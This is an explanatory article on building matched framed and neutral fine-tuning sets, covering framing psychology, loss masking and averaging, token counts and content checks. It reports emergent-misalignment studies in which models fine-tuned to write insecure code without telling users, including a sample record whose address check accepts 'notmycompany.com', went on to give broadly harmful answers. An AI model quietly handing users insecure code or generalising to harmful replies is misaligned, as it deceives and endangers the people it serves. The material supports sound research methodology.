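# Matching length, format and style between framed and neutral fine-tuning sets

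## What it means for two training sets to differ only in framing

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a comparatively small set of chosen texts. Developers use it to change how a model behaves. Some researchers also use it to test whether the way a text presents its content affects behaviour separately from the content itself. They fine-tune one copy of a model on text built around a metaphor, a stated purpose or a persona, and another copy on text that gives the same facts or advice plainly. They then compare how the two copies answer the same test questions.

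A comparison between framed and neutral training sets is easy to get wrong. A metaphor adds words, so the framed text tends to be longer. Someone who writes in a persona may also punctuate differently, or add an opening instruction that the neutral text lacks. If the copies of the model trained on the two sets then behave differently, any of these differences could be the reason.

The content of a text is the facts or advice it conveys, and its framing is the way it presents them, whether through metaphor, stated purpose, persona or tone. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, follow the communication scholar Robert Entman, for whom framing means emphasising particular problems, causes, moral judgements or solutions. The framed set is the training data with the framing under study, and the neutral set has the same content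 in plain words. A surface difference is any other difference between the two sets, such as length, layout, vocabulary, punctuation or system prompt (an instruction, normally hidden from the user, that precedes the conversation). A condition is one version of the training data together with the models trained on it.

### The crime experiments

Psychologists studied the effects of framing on people before anyone studied them in language models. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city. The crime statistics were identical. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police and jails, compared with 56% of the virus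 group. In another experiment, the reports differed only in one word, "beast" or "virus", and the figures were 71% and 54%.

The two groups gave the same proposals when they had seen the word only in a separate task beforehand, where they had to name a synonym for it. The metaphor affected which aspect of the crime problem people chose to investigate when it was in the first sentence of the report, but not when it was in the last.

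All of these experiments compare one metaphor with another. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a plain version that began "Crime is a problem". They also wrote versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could prolong either metaphor. Participants ranked five policies that Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) had used in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*. Across four experiments, the last with 1,026 participants, the frame had no detectable effect. Two of the experiments also recorded opinions before participants read the report, and in both, participants moved towards enforcement whichever version they read. Anyone who had compared only the before and after opinions of people who read the beast version would have attributed the shift to the metaphor, although the plain version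 produced it too. A researcher could make the same mistake by comparing a model fine-tuned on framed text only with the original model.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, disputed the null result. Their survey showed that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watches, as social reform rather than enforcement. With that policy recoded, beast readers were about five percentage points more likely to choose enforcement, both in the last experiment of Steen and colleagues and in a new one. Recoding after the fact is somewhat suspect, but in a further experiment that offered only street patrols or school reform, 61% of beast readers chose patrols, against 53% of the other readers. The effect is probably real, but less than half the size first reported. Brugman and colleagues pooled 91 studies that had a non-metaphorical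 version, which the 2011 experiments lacked, and found an average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Effects in language models may be larger, but nobody designing such an experiment should count on a framing effect large enough to detect despite a careless difference in length.

### How fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning starts from example conversations, each with a question and the reply that the model should learn to give. Software wraps every conversation in a chat template, a fixed set of markers and role labels that separate the user's text from the assistant's. It then splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the sequence the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of the reply become more probable. The quantity that training lowers,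 called the loss, is the average negative log-probability of those tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k\in R_j}\log P_\theta(w_{j,k}\mid w_{j,1},\dots,w_{j,k-1}), \qquad M=\sum_{j=1}^{N}|R_j|$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $N$ is the number of conversations, $w_{j,k}$ is the token at position $k$ of conversation $j$, and $R_j$ is the set of reply positions in that conversation. A mask selects these positions, and $M$ is the number of loss-bearing tokens, meaning those the mask selects across the whole set. The model predicts each of these tokens from everything before it, including the question. A reply token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave it probability 0.9, and about 3 if the model gave it probability 0.05.

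Restricting the loss to the reply is an optional setting in TRL, a widely used training library, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Both conditions need the same setting, because different loss masks would mix the effect of the masking with the effect under study. *MathShikkha* (2026) uses one mask for this reason when it compares training on bare answers with training on worked solutions to Bangla mathematics problems.

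The formula does not distinguish the lesson a researcher has in mind from everything else in the reply. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the target it implies, which at each position gives probability 1 to the token in the training text and 0 to all others, even a good synonym. If the replies in one set favour semicolons or open with a command, predicting those features lowers the loss just as predicting the advice does. The model can also learn length this way, because the mask often includes the end-of-reply marker among the tokens trained on, as in *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025). Training mostly changes the model where the replies depart from what it would have written anyway, since a token already near probability 1 contributes almost nothing to the adjustment.

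### A running example

Suppose we have a set of 1,000 questions about how an AI assistant should respond when its operator, the business or person running it, corrects it. Each question has a neutral answer, which gives the advice plainly, and a framed answer, which gives the same advice with a metaphor of a ship and its captain. The example and its numbers are invented. One question is what an assistant should do when it is halfway through reorganising a company's customer records and its operator tells it to stop and return to the old categories, which the assistant thinks are worse than the new ones.

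The neutral answer reads:

> Stop the reorganisation and go back to the old categories. Tell the operator once, briefly, why you think the new ones work better, and say which records you have already changed. If the operator still wants the old categories, use them. The operator is responsible for the records and may know things you do not.

The framed answer reads:

> Stop the reorganisation and go back to the old categories, as a helmsman turns the wheel when the captain changes course. Tell the captain once, briefly, why you think the new ones work better, and say which records you have already changed. If the captain still wants the old categories, steer by them, because the captain answers for the ship and may know of rocks you cannot see.

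Suppose that, after fine-tuning, the framed copy accepts the operator's correction in 82% of new test cases and the neutral copy in 70%. Attributing the difference to framing requires knowing what the framed copy would have done if the same content had been framed neutrally. Nobody can observe one copy trained both ways from the same starting point, so the neutral copy stands in for the missing case. This is a closer comparison than psychologists can get, because two copies of a model start out identical, while Thibodeau and Boroditsky rely on random assignment to make two groups of people comparable.

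That makes it safe to say that the training data caused the 12-point gap, apart from chance variation between training runs. It does not show which property of the data caused it. Random assignment and identical copies both guard against differences between the subjects, but the problem here is differences between the texts.

### How a surface difference can pass for a framing effect

The framed answer above has 68 words and the neutral one 56. If all 1,000 pairs are like this, the framed copy trains on about a fifth more reply text, and the gap may come from the amount of training. The effect of the extra text depends on how the loss is averaged. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) sums the loss over the tokens of each example before averaging over examples, so longer examples contribute proportionally more. The clause about the helmsman also restates the advice to stop, so the framed copy trains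 on that advice twice, and a plain second sentence repeating it might have had the same effect. Even at equal length, the framed copy could change more, because "helmsman" is an improbable word in a passage about customer records and improbable tokens produce larger adjustments.

More training can change behaviour. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, run alongside experiments on masking metaphors, in which the share of seriously harmful answers rose from 2.27% after one pass through the training data to 47.1% after twenty. Twenty passes are a far bigger change than a fifth more words, as in the ship example, so the result shows the direction of the risk there but not its size.

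A habit of length or layout can also carry over into the test answers and change the score without changing the conduct it is meant to measure. Suppose the researcher counts a correction as accepted only if the answer both complies and lists the work already done. A copy that has learned to write longer answers is more likely to include the list, so it would score higher without being more willing to take a correction. Using numbered steps in one set and paragraphs in the other could have a similar effect if the person or program grading the answers detects compliance more easily in a list.

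The context in which the model learned the behaviour can also distort the comparison. Suppose every framed conversation opens with a system prompt that places the assistant aboard a ship, while the neutral conversations have no system prompt. The framed copy may learn to accept corrections mainly when that prompt is present, which is conditional learning (some authors call it conditionalization). If the researcher tests both copies with the ship prompt, only the framed copy is in its training format, so the gap between them widens. Without the prompt, the gap may shrink or vanish even if the metaphor in the answers had a real effect. The test can therefore overstate or understate the metaphor's effect. This route and the carried-over habit are inferences from the training objective, and how strongly either operates in a given model needs to be measured.

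### When matching removes the framing

An experimenter can also over-match the two sets, removing part of the framing itself, and the likely outcome is a false null. The easiest way to shorten the framed answer to 56 words is to cut the helmsman. Matching the vocabulary of the two answers would also remove the wheel, the steering and the rocks, leaving the neutral answer with "captain" in place of "operator". If the two copies then behaved alike, the experimenter would learn very little about the ship metaphor.

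The crime experiments give some reason to worry that matching layouts could weaken a framing. A word that changed people's proposals when it appeared in the first sentence of a report had no detectable effect in the last sentence or in a separate task. An editor who moved every metaphor to the end of the answer to keep the layouts alike might remove their effect in the same way, although position may not affect a model in training as it affects a human reader. Brugman and colleagues also found a larger average effect for frames that shape the whole logic of a message (0.22 standard deviations) than for frames that consist of metaphorical wording (0.04). Those averages come from different studies on different topics, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a framing cut back to a few words may lose most of its effect.

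Choosing the neutral text is also difficult. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had 248 people rate the opening lines on scales of 0 to 100. "Crime is a problem" made crime seem much less severe (58) than the beast metaphor (80) or the virus metaphor (78) did. "Crime is a horrific problem" matched the metaphors on severity (81), but people rated it a far more conventional phrase than either. They concluded that removing the metaphor produces a different stimulus, not a neutral one. This is a good reason not to treat the neutral set as a zero point, but a weaker reason not to have one, since researchers can still measure the ship metaphor's effect relative to a particular plain text, as long as they publish both.

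A workable test for deciding what to match is whether someone could write the ship metaphor without the feature in question. The extra 12 words aren't part of the framing, because a shorter metaphor or a fuller plain answer would remove the difference. The same is true of semicolons and numbered steps. The word "captain" has to stay because the metaphor needs it. The rocks are harder to classify. They make ignoring the operator look more dangerous than the neutral answer does, and one researcher may regard that as the whole point of a ship metaphor while another regards it as an extra claim that the neutral answer should also contain. Either choice is defensible if the researcher makes it before seeing the results, because it determines which counterfactual the experiment tests.

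## Writing the framed and neutral versions from one source

It is better to start from a document that is neither framed nor neutral and produce both versions from it using the same steps. Adding the metaphor to existing plain answers is quicker, but any accidental changes, such as extra words or a lost point, then appear only in the framed set.

### From a list of points to a pair of answers

The researcher first fixes the content items. Each item is a question together with the points that any answer to it must make, written as short literal statements. For the question about the customer records, the list could read:

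1. Stop the reorganisation and restore the old categories.
2. Tell the operator once, briefly, why the new categories seem better.
3. Say which records have already changed.
4. Use the old categories if the operator still wants them.
5. The operator is responsible for the records.
6. The operator may know things that the assistant does not.

Finishing all 1,000 lists before writing any metaphors helps, because a researcher who picks questions with the ship metaphor in mind will tend to choose ones that suit it. The comparison would still be fair, since both sets share the questions, but the result would hold only for questions of that kind.

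The next step is to write one instruction for the model that will produce the answers, with a slot for the framing:

> Answer the question in one paragraph of 60 to 70 words. Make every point on the list, in order, and add no others. [Framing instruction]

The slot holds "Express the advice through a ship and its captain" for the framed answer and "Express the advice literally, in terms of an assistant and its operator" for the neutral one. Leaving the slot empty for the neutral answer would be a mistake, because any style instruction may change how a model writes.

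Both versions then come from the same model with the same sampling settings, which control how random its word choices are. The number of attempts needs to match too. If the researcher keeps the best of five ship answers but accepts the first plain one, the framed set will be better written because of the extra attempts rather than the framing.

Some answers will fail the researcher's quality checks. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the checks reject 100 framed answers and 20 neutral ones, and 10 questions lose both. Dropping only the rejected answers leaves 900 framed and 980 neutral, and 90 of the neutral answers have no framed partner. If many of those 90 are about deleting data, because the metaphor reads oddly there, the neutral copy trains on advice about deletion that the framed copy never sees. Dropping a question from both sets whenever either answer fails prevents this and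 leaves 890 pairs. The result then covers fewer questions, so the researcher should also publish the dropped ones.

### Why the neutral text needs rewriting too

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 plain answers that a colleague wrote by hand, and asks a model to rewrite each one using the ship metaphor. The framed set now differs from the neutral set in who wrote it as well as in the metaphor. If the model tends to use dashes or end with a general remark, those habits will appear only in the framed set. If the two fine-tuned copies then behave differently, the researcher can't tell whether the metaphor or the habits caused the difference.

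FrameRef, the dataset De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) built for *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, has this gap. It contains 191,817 short factual claims, each in its original wording and in five framed versions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote all the framed versions, while the originals kept their wording from two existing fact-checking datasets. Framed versions can reasonably be compared with each other because the same model wrote them, but comparing a framed claim with its original mixes the effect of the framing with that of Llama's prose. De Lima and colleagues also had 120 participants judge 40 claims in all six versions. How often participants accepted false claims depended on the version (p = 0.038), but that test pools the originals with the rewrites, so some of the variation could come from the rewriting itself.

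A sixth rewrite in plain language, from the same model and under the same rules, would have closed the gap. It would have added to processing that already took about 257 hours on each of three graphics processors, but for a set of 1,000 answers the extra computing time is trivial.

Rewriting the neutral text doesn't make the two versions quite equal, because a model asked to restate a plain answer plainly may copy most of it, but has to compose a framed answer almost from scratch. This is the main reason to write both versions from a list of points, which gives the model no finished answer to copy.

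### Substituting words in place

Researchers who build the two versions in another way accept some loss of control, and how much depends on the method. The one that disturbs the text least is to swap the metaphorical words for literal ones and leave everything else alone. Eight swaps turn the ship answer into this:

> Stop the reorganisation and go back to the old categories, as a clerk would when the operator changes instructions. Tell the operator once, briefly, why you think the new categories work better, and say which records you have already changed. If the operator still wants the old categories, use them, because the operator is responsible for the records and may know of problems you cannot see.

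The neutral answer has the same length (68 words), punctuation and order of points as the framed answer. A short script could make the swaps across the whole set, which would avoid introducing a second model's style.

A comparison has no literal equivalent with the same structure, so the neutral version still contains one, with a clerk in an office hierarchy in place of the ship's hierarchy. If the two fine-tuned copies accept corrections equally often, the ship may have no effect, or the clerk may have the same effect as the ship. Cutting the clause about the clerk would remove that comparison but make the neutral version shorter than the framed one. "Problems" is also weaker than "rocks", and the crime reports in the first section showed how easily such a swap changes the apparent severity of a situation. Substitution works well for framings carried by single words, such as "beast" against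 "virus", but badly for extended metaphors.

### Paraphrasing into literal language

A paraphrase gives up the sentence structure in order to get rid of the comparison. The neutral answer in the first section is one, at 56 words. A fuller paraphrase, written to the 60-to-70-word instruction, might read:

> Stop the reorganisation and go back to the old categories, because the operator's latest instruction replaces the one before it. Tell the operator once, briefly, why you think the new ones work better, and say which records you have already changed. If the operator still wants the old categories, use them, because the operator is responsible for the records and may know of problems you cannot see.

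This version has 67 words and doesn't mention a clerk. The plain reason in the first sentence fills the space the helmsman took up, so the neutral copy no longer gives the model less text to train on. Matching word counts is only a start because models train on tokens, which the next section covers.

But the new reason is not on the list of six points. The helmsman clause arguably implies that a later order replaces an earlier one, though it never states it, and the paraphrase does. Paraphrasing tends to go wrong in this way: a literal sentence has to commit itself where a metaphor can stay vague, and the model that writes it will fill the space with something. A paraphrase can also bring in a register of its own. Asked for literal language, a model may produce the voice of a staff handbook, and the experiment then compares a ship with a handbook. Comparing several plain versions would give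 some idea of how much this matters. (Leaving the metaphors in place and masking them during training is an alternative, which comes up later in connection with attribution.)

### Changing only the request

Both methods described so far change the reply, which is the text the model learns to produce. A researcher can instead put the framing in the user's turn and keep the replies identical in both sets. The strongest published example comes from research on emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples makes a model behave harmfully across many subjects.

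In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reprints one training record, in which the user asks for help completing a script that fetches alerts from a web address. The assistant's code is supposed to accept only addresses within the company's domain, but its pattern also accepts "notmycompany.com".

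For the control, Betley and colleagues changed the request so that the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The insecure set has 6,000 rows, and they state in the *Peer Review File* for the journal version that the educational set contains the same code and differs only in the user prompts.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the original experiments found no emergent misalignment in the educational models. When they returned to the educational set, its requests again suppressed misalignment on the standard test questions. The ordinary insecure code can have a large effect on susceptible models. The replies in the *Peer Review File* cite a follow-up study by Chua and colleagues in which GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 48% of the time.

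The control is less informative for models that show little emergent misalignment. One referee pointed out that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the preregistered questions about 3% of the time or less. For those models, even a control that scored zero would be at most about three percentage points below the main condition.

Because the replies are identical, this design rules out several explanations at once. The same referee had asked for a control with harmless code that used sinister words such as "exploit" and "payload", to test whether the vocabulary was responsible. The authors answered that "exploit" never occurs in the insecure set and "payload" occurs five times in 6,000 rows, always in a function call. They added that if the vocabulary of the code mattered, the educational models would show the effect too. This is a good argument, and it depends on the replies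 being identical.

The changed request is also longer than the ordinary ones and adds words about teaching and security. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the additions vary in form. This keeps the model from tying the behaviour to one exact sentence, but all the additions share a topic. The referee argued that these phrases might work as "strong contextual anchors" that override the broader lesson, without the model representing the user's purpose at all. The authors replied with evidence that emergent misalignment also arises from bad medical and financial advice, and that the internal features behind it resemble a toxic persona. This evidence does not show whether the educational phrases act as a cue, and later tests with training-like prompts, described in the section on chat format, give the referee's objection some support.

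The educational models may also have had less to learn from the same replies, because insecure code is more probable after a request for it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that, after training, educational models write insecure code about as often as models trained on the unmodified set, so they evidently learned the narrow behaviour. This makes weak training a less likely explanation for the missing misalignment, although training can change two models by different amounts and still leave them writing insecure code at the same rate.

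In the ship example, this design would put the captain in the question and keep the plain answer. It would then measure the effect of a framed request rather than the effect of learning to write in the framing.

### Generating each set independently

The easiest and least controlled method is to ask a model for 1,000 ship-metaphor answers about accepting corrections and, separately, for 1,000 plain ones. The two sets could differ in which situations they cover and how often they recommend accepting the correction. The ship answers might well contain more emergencies. If the fine-tuned copies then behaved differently, a researcher could not tell whether the metaphor or these differences in content were responsible.

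Using the same questions in both sets removes much of the problem. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compare harmful with safe answers rather than framed with neutral ones, but their dataset is a useful model. It combines three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising a text and summarising one). Each of the 12 combinations has 4,500 questions, each with a safe and a harmful reply. The safe and harmful versions share the same fixed split of 4,100 training questions and 400 test questions, so Askin and colleagues can state that the two training sets for each combination differ only in the reply.

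The replies differ in more than harmfulness because Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote them under different instructions, which called for a confident, professional tone in the harmful replies and for caution and referrals in the safe ones. When one user asks about stopping an antidepressant after nine months, the harmful reply opens with "That's wonderful to hear!" and the safe one mentions the danger in its first sentence. A model trained on the harmful set could learn cheerfulness and certainty along with harmful medical advice. This matters little in a study of where harmful behaviour spreads, since tone and harmfulness are mixed in the same way in every cell. It would invalidate a framing experiment, where tone is often what is being studied.

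The grid also shows why the content items should cover several tasks as well as several topics. After fine-tuning on one cell, harmful behaviour spread more readily to the same task in another domain than to another task in the same domain. The pattern was stronger in an artificial version of the grid, where a small model learned rules for picking elements out of sequences. Training it on wrong answers to one task in one domain raised the rate of wrong answers on that task by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains. On the other five tasks, the rise ranged from about zero to 78 points. If framing effects spread the same way, an experiment that uses only advice questions could miss an effect on summaries, or make an effect limited to advice look general.

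The grid illustrates why filters should be identical. Askin and colleagues had a second model score the candidate replies from 0 to 100 for alignment, and kept harmful replies that scored below 30, or below 40 for summaries. They sensibly raised the limit for summaries because they had read some and found that the stricter limit missed ones that left out important caveats. But Llama-3.1-8B models trained on the harmful summaries gave harmful answers across the grid 22.7% of the time, against 69.4% for models trained on harmful tutoring, and a reader cannot tell how much of that difference comes from the task and how much from milder examples.

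Sometimes the two sets have to be generated separately, and then the instructions need to match as closely as possible. Betley and colleagues also trained models on sequences of numbers with sinister associations. As controls, they trained further models on numbers that GPT-4o had generated with no system prompt, and on numbers it had generated with a similar but benign one. Neither produced emergent misalignment. The benign prompt is the better control because it shows that using a similar system prompt to generate the numbers wasn't enough to cause the effect.

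### Checking that the content survived

No method guarantees that both versions make the same points, so the pairs need checking. FrameRef has the most extensive published check of this kind. De Lima and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep the main assertion constant, so that the original and restated claims would answer the same yes-or-no question. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then compared each restatement with its original, wrote a short rationale and gave a pass or fail verdict.

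| Framing | Some of the wording added to the sample claim | Restatements that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | "According to a widely recognized authority on historical figures" | 97.2% |
| Sensationalist | "Blasting onto the music scene" | 96.1% |
| Emotional | "legendary blues guitarist" | 94.4% |
| Prestige | "renowned blues guitarist" | 91.3% |
| Consensus | "It is widely acknowledged that" | 80.8% |

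De Lima and colleagues published the failure rates for each framing, which is good practice. The verifier judged that one claim in five changed its meaning when Llama tried to present it as widely agreed. But they removed failed restatements individually, so the consensus portion of the training data covers fewer claims than the authoritative portion. Dropping every claim that had a failed version would have removed at least 19% of the claims, and about 35% if the failures were independent of one another. They did balance the framings for one of their evaluations, using 22,005 claims with six versions of each.

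The check is lenient. The emotional version of the sample claim reads "Texas is the birthplace of the legendary blues guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan", which leaves out Dallas. If he had been born in Houston, the original would be false but the restatement would still be true. The verifier's instructions also allowed extra information that supported the framing, as long as the main question stayed the same. A pass therefore means roughly that the two sentences are about the same thing, which is not enough for a fine-tuning comparison.

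For a stricter check, a person or a model reads each answer without seeing the other version and lists every claim and recommendation in it as a short literal statement. Someone else then gets the two lists for each question in random order and marks every statement that appears in only one of them. This second reader compares lists instead of answers because mentions of helmsmen and rocks would reveal which answer was framed. In FrameRef, by contrast, the verifier knew which sentence was the original and which framing the other one carried.

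In the running example, the fuller paraphrase would fail this check because its list would include "the operator's latest instruction replaces the earlier one", and the list for the ship answer probably would not. The researcher can then cut the sentence, or add the same reason to the framed answer, and run the check again. The researcher should publish the share of pairs with at least one unmatched statement, before and after repairs, with separate figures for points missing from each version. A lopsided result is more worrying than a slightly higher rate, because missing points partly cancel only when they occur on both sides.

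The checker also makes mistakes. Askin and colleagues had a person label 400 of the answers that their automated judge had scored for harmfulness, and the two agreed on 88% to 96%, depending on the task. A checker with a similar error rate could not be used to show that only 2% of pairs differ in content. Deleting one point from each of 50 answers and counting how many deletions the checker detects would directly estimate how often it misses a difference.

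### Facts that a framing implies

Two answers can make the same points and still leave a reader with different beliefs. Survey researchers have long faced this problem. If a question calls a foreign country a democracy, respondents may also picture a rich country or an ally, and their answers then reflect the wealth and the alliance as well. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) named the property that such questions lack "information equivalence". Versions of a question have this property when they do not change what respondents believe about background facts that the researcher did not mean to vary.

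The ship metaphor brings in many background facts, including two that are not in the list of six points. A captain usually has more experience than a helmsman, and a mistake at the wheel can drown them both. A model that has learned from ship stories that disobeying a captain gets people killed might accept corrections more often because it expects worse consequences. Plain sentences about consequences could then have the same effect.

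Extracting claims will not catch this reliably, because the answers imply these facts without stating them. It is better for the researcher to show people one version or the other and ask how much damage would follow if the assistant ignored the operator, or whether the assistant or the operator knows more about the records. The researcher can also show one version to the original model, before any fine-tuning, and ask it the same questions. If the replies differ between versions, the researcher has to decide, as with the rocks in the first section, whether the neutral answer should state the implied fact too.

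De Lima and colleagues tried to choose framings that need no new facts. They ruled out moral, political and consequence-based framings because these usually bring in further implications. But their authoritative framing credits the claim to an expert whom the original never mentions. A reader who then finds the claim more credible is responding to evidence, or apparent evidence, as well as to presentation.

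The educational control goes further and deliberately changes what the user knows. A user who requests insecure code for a class knows that the code is insecure, while a user who asks for ordinary help does not, so the assistant deceives only the second user. Betley and colleagues need this difference because they conclude that a dataset causes emergent misalignment only if it implicitly encodes malicious intent. To isolate the effect of the educational wording, a researcher would need another set in which the requests mention a class but the user still does not know that the code is insecure.

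## Matching token counts and the amount of training

Two sets can have the same questions and cover the same points but still give a model different amounts of training. Suppose a researcher writes the ship answers and the plain answers without a word limit. Both come out longer than the sample pair about customer records, and the ship answers average 140 tokens, while the plain ones average 100.

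### Five quantities that people call length

The "length" of a training set can mean its number of examples, its total tokens or its loss-bearing tokens. People also use the word loosely for the number of optimizer steps or epochs. An optimizer step is one adjustment of the model's parameters, which the software makes after computing the loss on a batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the training set. With $N$ examples, an average reply length of $\bar{n}$ tokens, $E$ epochs and batches of $B$ examples,

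$$\text{steps}=\frac{EN}{B},\qquad \text{loss-bearing tokens}=EN\bar{n}$$

With 1,000 items and batches of 20, both copies take 50 steps per epoch, but the framed copy has 140,000 reply tokens and the neutral one has 100,000. Only $\bar{n}$ differs, so adding data to equalise the tokens would make the copies differ in some other way. The table assumes the question and the chat markers add 60 tokens to every example.

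| Training run | Different items | Epochs | Batch size | Steps | Reply tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framed set | 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 50 | 140,000 | 200,000 |
| Neutral set | 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 50 | 100,000 | 160,000 |
| Neutral set plus 400 new items | 1,400 | 1 | 20 | 70 | 140,000 | 224,000 |
| Neutral set with 400 items repeated | 1,000 | 1.4 | 20 | 70 | 140,000 | 224,000 |
| Neutral set plus 400 new items, larger batches | 1,400 | 1 | 28 | 50 | 140,000 | 224,000 |
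| Neutral set with 140-token replies | 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 50 | 140,000 | 200,000 |

Adding 400 neutral items equalises the reply tokens, but the neutral copy then takes 20 more steps and trains on 400 questions that aren't in the framed set. It also processes more text overall, because each new item includes a question. Repeating 400 existing items instead avoids the new content, but the neutral copy then trains on some answers twice.

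Larger batches bring the steps back to 50, but batch size is itself a training setting. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups of settings for fine-tuning one mathematics model on one dataset. The average score fell from 53.8 to 48.3 with a learning rate ten times lower, a different learning-rate schedule and batches twice as large. All three settings changed together, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from batch size.

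Extra items can change behaviour too. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested mixing ordinary data into harmful training sets. Adding more ordinary data always reduced misalignment outside the training domain, but when the data was chosen in the simplest way, it also made the models' answers less coherent. In *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open models, most scores rose as the fine-tuning set grew, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell. The 400 extra items could therefore shift the result in either direction.

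Fixing the number of epochs and letting the number of steps vary makes sense when dataset size is part of what the researcher wants to judge. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fixing It in Post*, which compared large public fine-tuning sets using two epochs and a batch size of 128 for each. Their own mixture of 808,000 examples took about 12,600 steps, against about 14,700 for the 939,000 examples in the Tulu set, and gave Llama-3.1-8B a slightly higher average score (51.6 against 50.3). This comparison is useful to a developer choosing between the two sets. In a framing experiment, the number of examples is not of interest and pairing the questions already fixes it, so the researcher only has to equalise the replies.

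According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the TRL training library logs the steps, the epochs and the total tokens processed. The researcher has to separately count the tokens that contribute to the loss.

### How averaging dilutes the advice

Suppose a batch has $b$ replies, reply $i$ has $n_i$ loss-bearing tokens, and $S_i$ is the sum of their negative log-probabilities. Software can combine the replies by averaging over tokens, by averaging over replies, or by summing:

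$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i n_i},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reply}}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_i\frac{S_i}{n_i},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}}=\sum_i S_i$$

Averaging over tokens, as in the first section's formula, gives every token in the batch the same weight. Averaging over replies gives every reply the same weight, so each token of a long reply counts for less. Summing gives every token a weight of 1, so the total grows with length.

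Suppose each framed reply has 100 tokens of advice and 40 of framing, though real metaphors don't separate so cleanly ("steer by them" both advises and frames). Under either kind of averaging, the framing gets 40/140, or 28.6%, of the weight and the advice gets 71.4%, compared with 100% in the neutral set. The framed copy may therefore learn the advice less thoroughly. This would counteract the risk described in the first section, that longer replies mean more training, so a length difference can hide a framing effect as well as imitate one.

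Adding a 40-token filler to each neutral reply puts 71.4% of the weight on the advice in both sets. But the model also learns the filler, which carries the other 28.6%. A filler that restates the advice or warns of consequences creates a new difference between the sets. The section on placebo framings covers how to choose one that doesn't.

Summing the loss reduces the need for filler less than the token weights suggest. In a batch of 20, the advice has a total weight of 2,000 in both conditions, and the framing adds 800 on top. But TRL's default optimizer, AdamW, divides each parameter's adjustment by a running estimate of how large that parameter's recent gradients have been (a gradient is the set of slopes showing how the loss would change with each parameter). Multiplying every loss by the same constant therefore leaves the adjustments nearly unchanged. If every framed reply has 140 tokens,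 the summed loss is 2,800 times the average, and the framing competes with the advice as much as it does under averaging. *Tulu 3* still needed a different learning rate for summed losses, so the two settings are not interchangeable in practice.

For the same reason, 28.6% is a share of the weight in the loss, not of the change in the model. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of models trained on speech, warns against reading such weights as ratios of AdamW's adjustments. Improbable tokens also produce larger adjustments (see the first section). If the original model has an average loss of 3 on the framing tokens and 1 on the advice tokens, the framing accounts for 120 of the 220 units of loss in a reply, or 55%. A bland filler with an average loss of 0.5 would account for 20 of 120, or 17%. Equal token counts remove the difference in length, but the two sets will usually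 still differ in how much there is to learn. The researcher can measure that difference by running the original model over both sets before training.

### Which average the software computes

Developers disagree about how to combine the losses. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two reinforcement-learning runs that differed only in the order of averaging. One drifted towards concise answers and the other towards rambling ones. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) warns that averaging over tokens lets long examples dominate, while averaging over examples encourages brevity. As a compromise, it weights each example by the inverse square root of the number of tokens the model must predict in that example.

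Djuhera and colleagues used a summed loss, the default in their training framework, because their examples varied in length and they didn't want short ones to have disproportionate influence. They did not test this choice. *Tulu 3* compared several loss types and learning rates by fine-tuning Llama 3.0, and a summed loss at one particular learning rate gave the best average score. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) found a much larger difference between losses when training models to spot faulty code. Summing scored 0.72 and averaging scored 0.57, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. These comparisons show that two conditions need the same loss, but they measure skill, so they don't show which loss is best for detecting a framing effect.

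Using the same settings file for both doesn't guarantee this. When a batch of 20 doesn't fit in memory, software splits it into mini-batches and adds up their gradients before taking one step, which is called gradient accumulation. A true token average divides the total loss by the total number of tokens across all the mini-batches. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) acknowledged that its Transformers library had instead been averaging the mini-batch averages, which gives a mini-batch of short replies as much weight as one of long replies. With one reply per mini-batch, the library was averaging over replies when its users thought it was averaging over tokens. Hugging Face corrected this, but anyone who writes a custom loss function still has to include the token count, according to the *Transformers documentation*.

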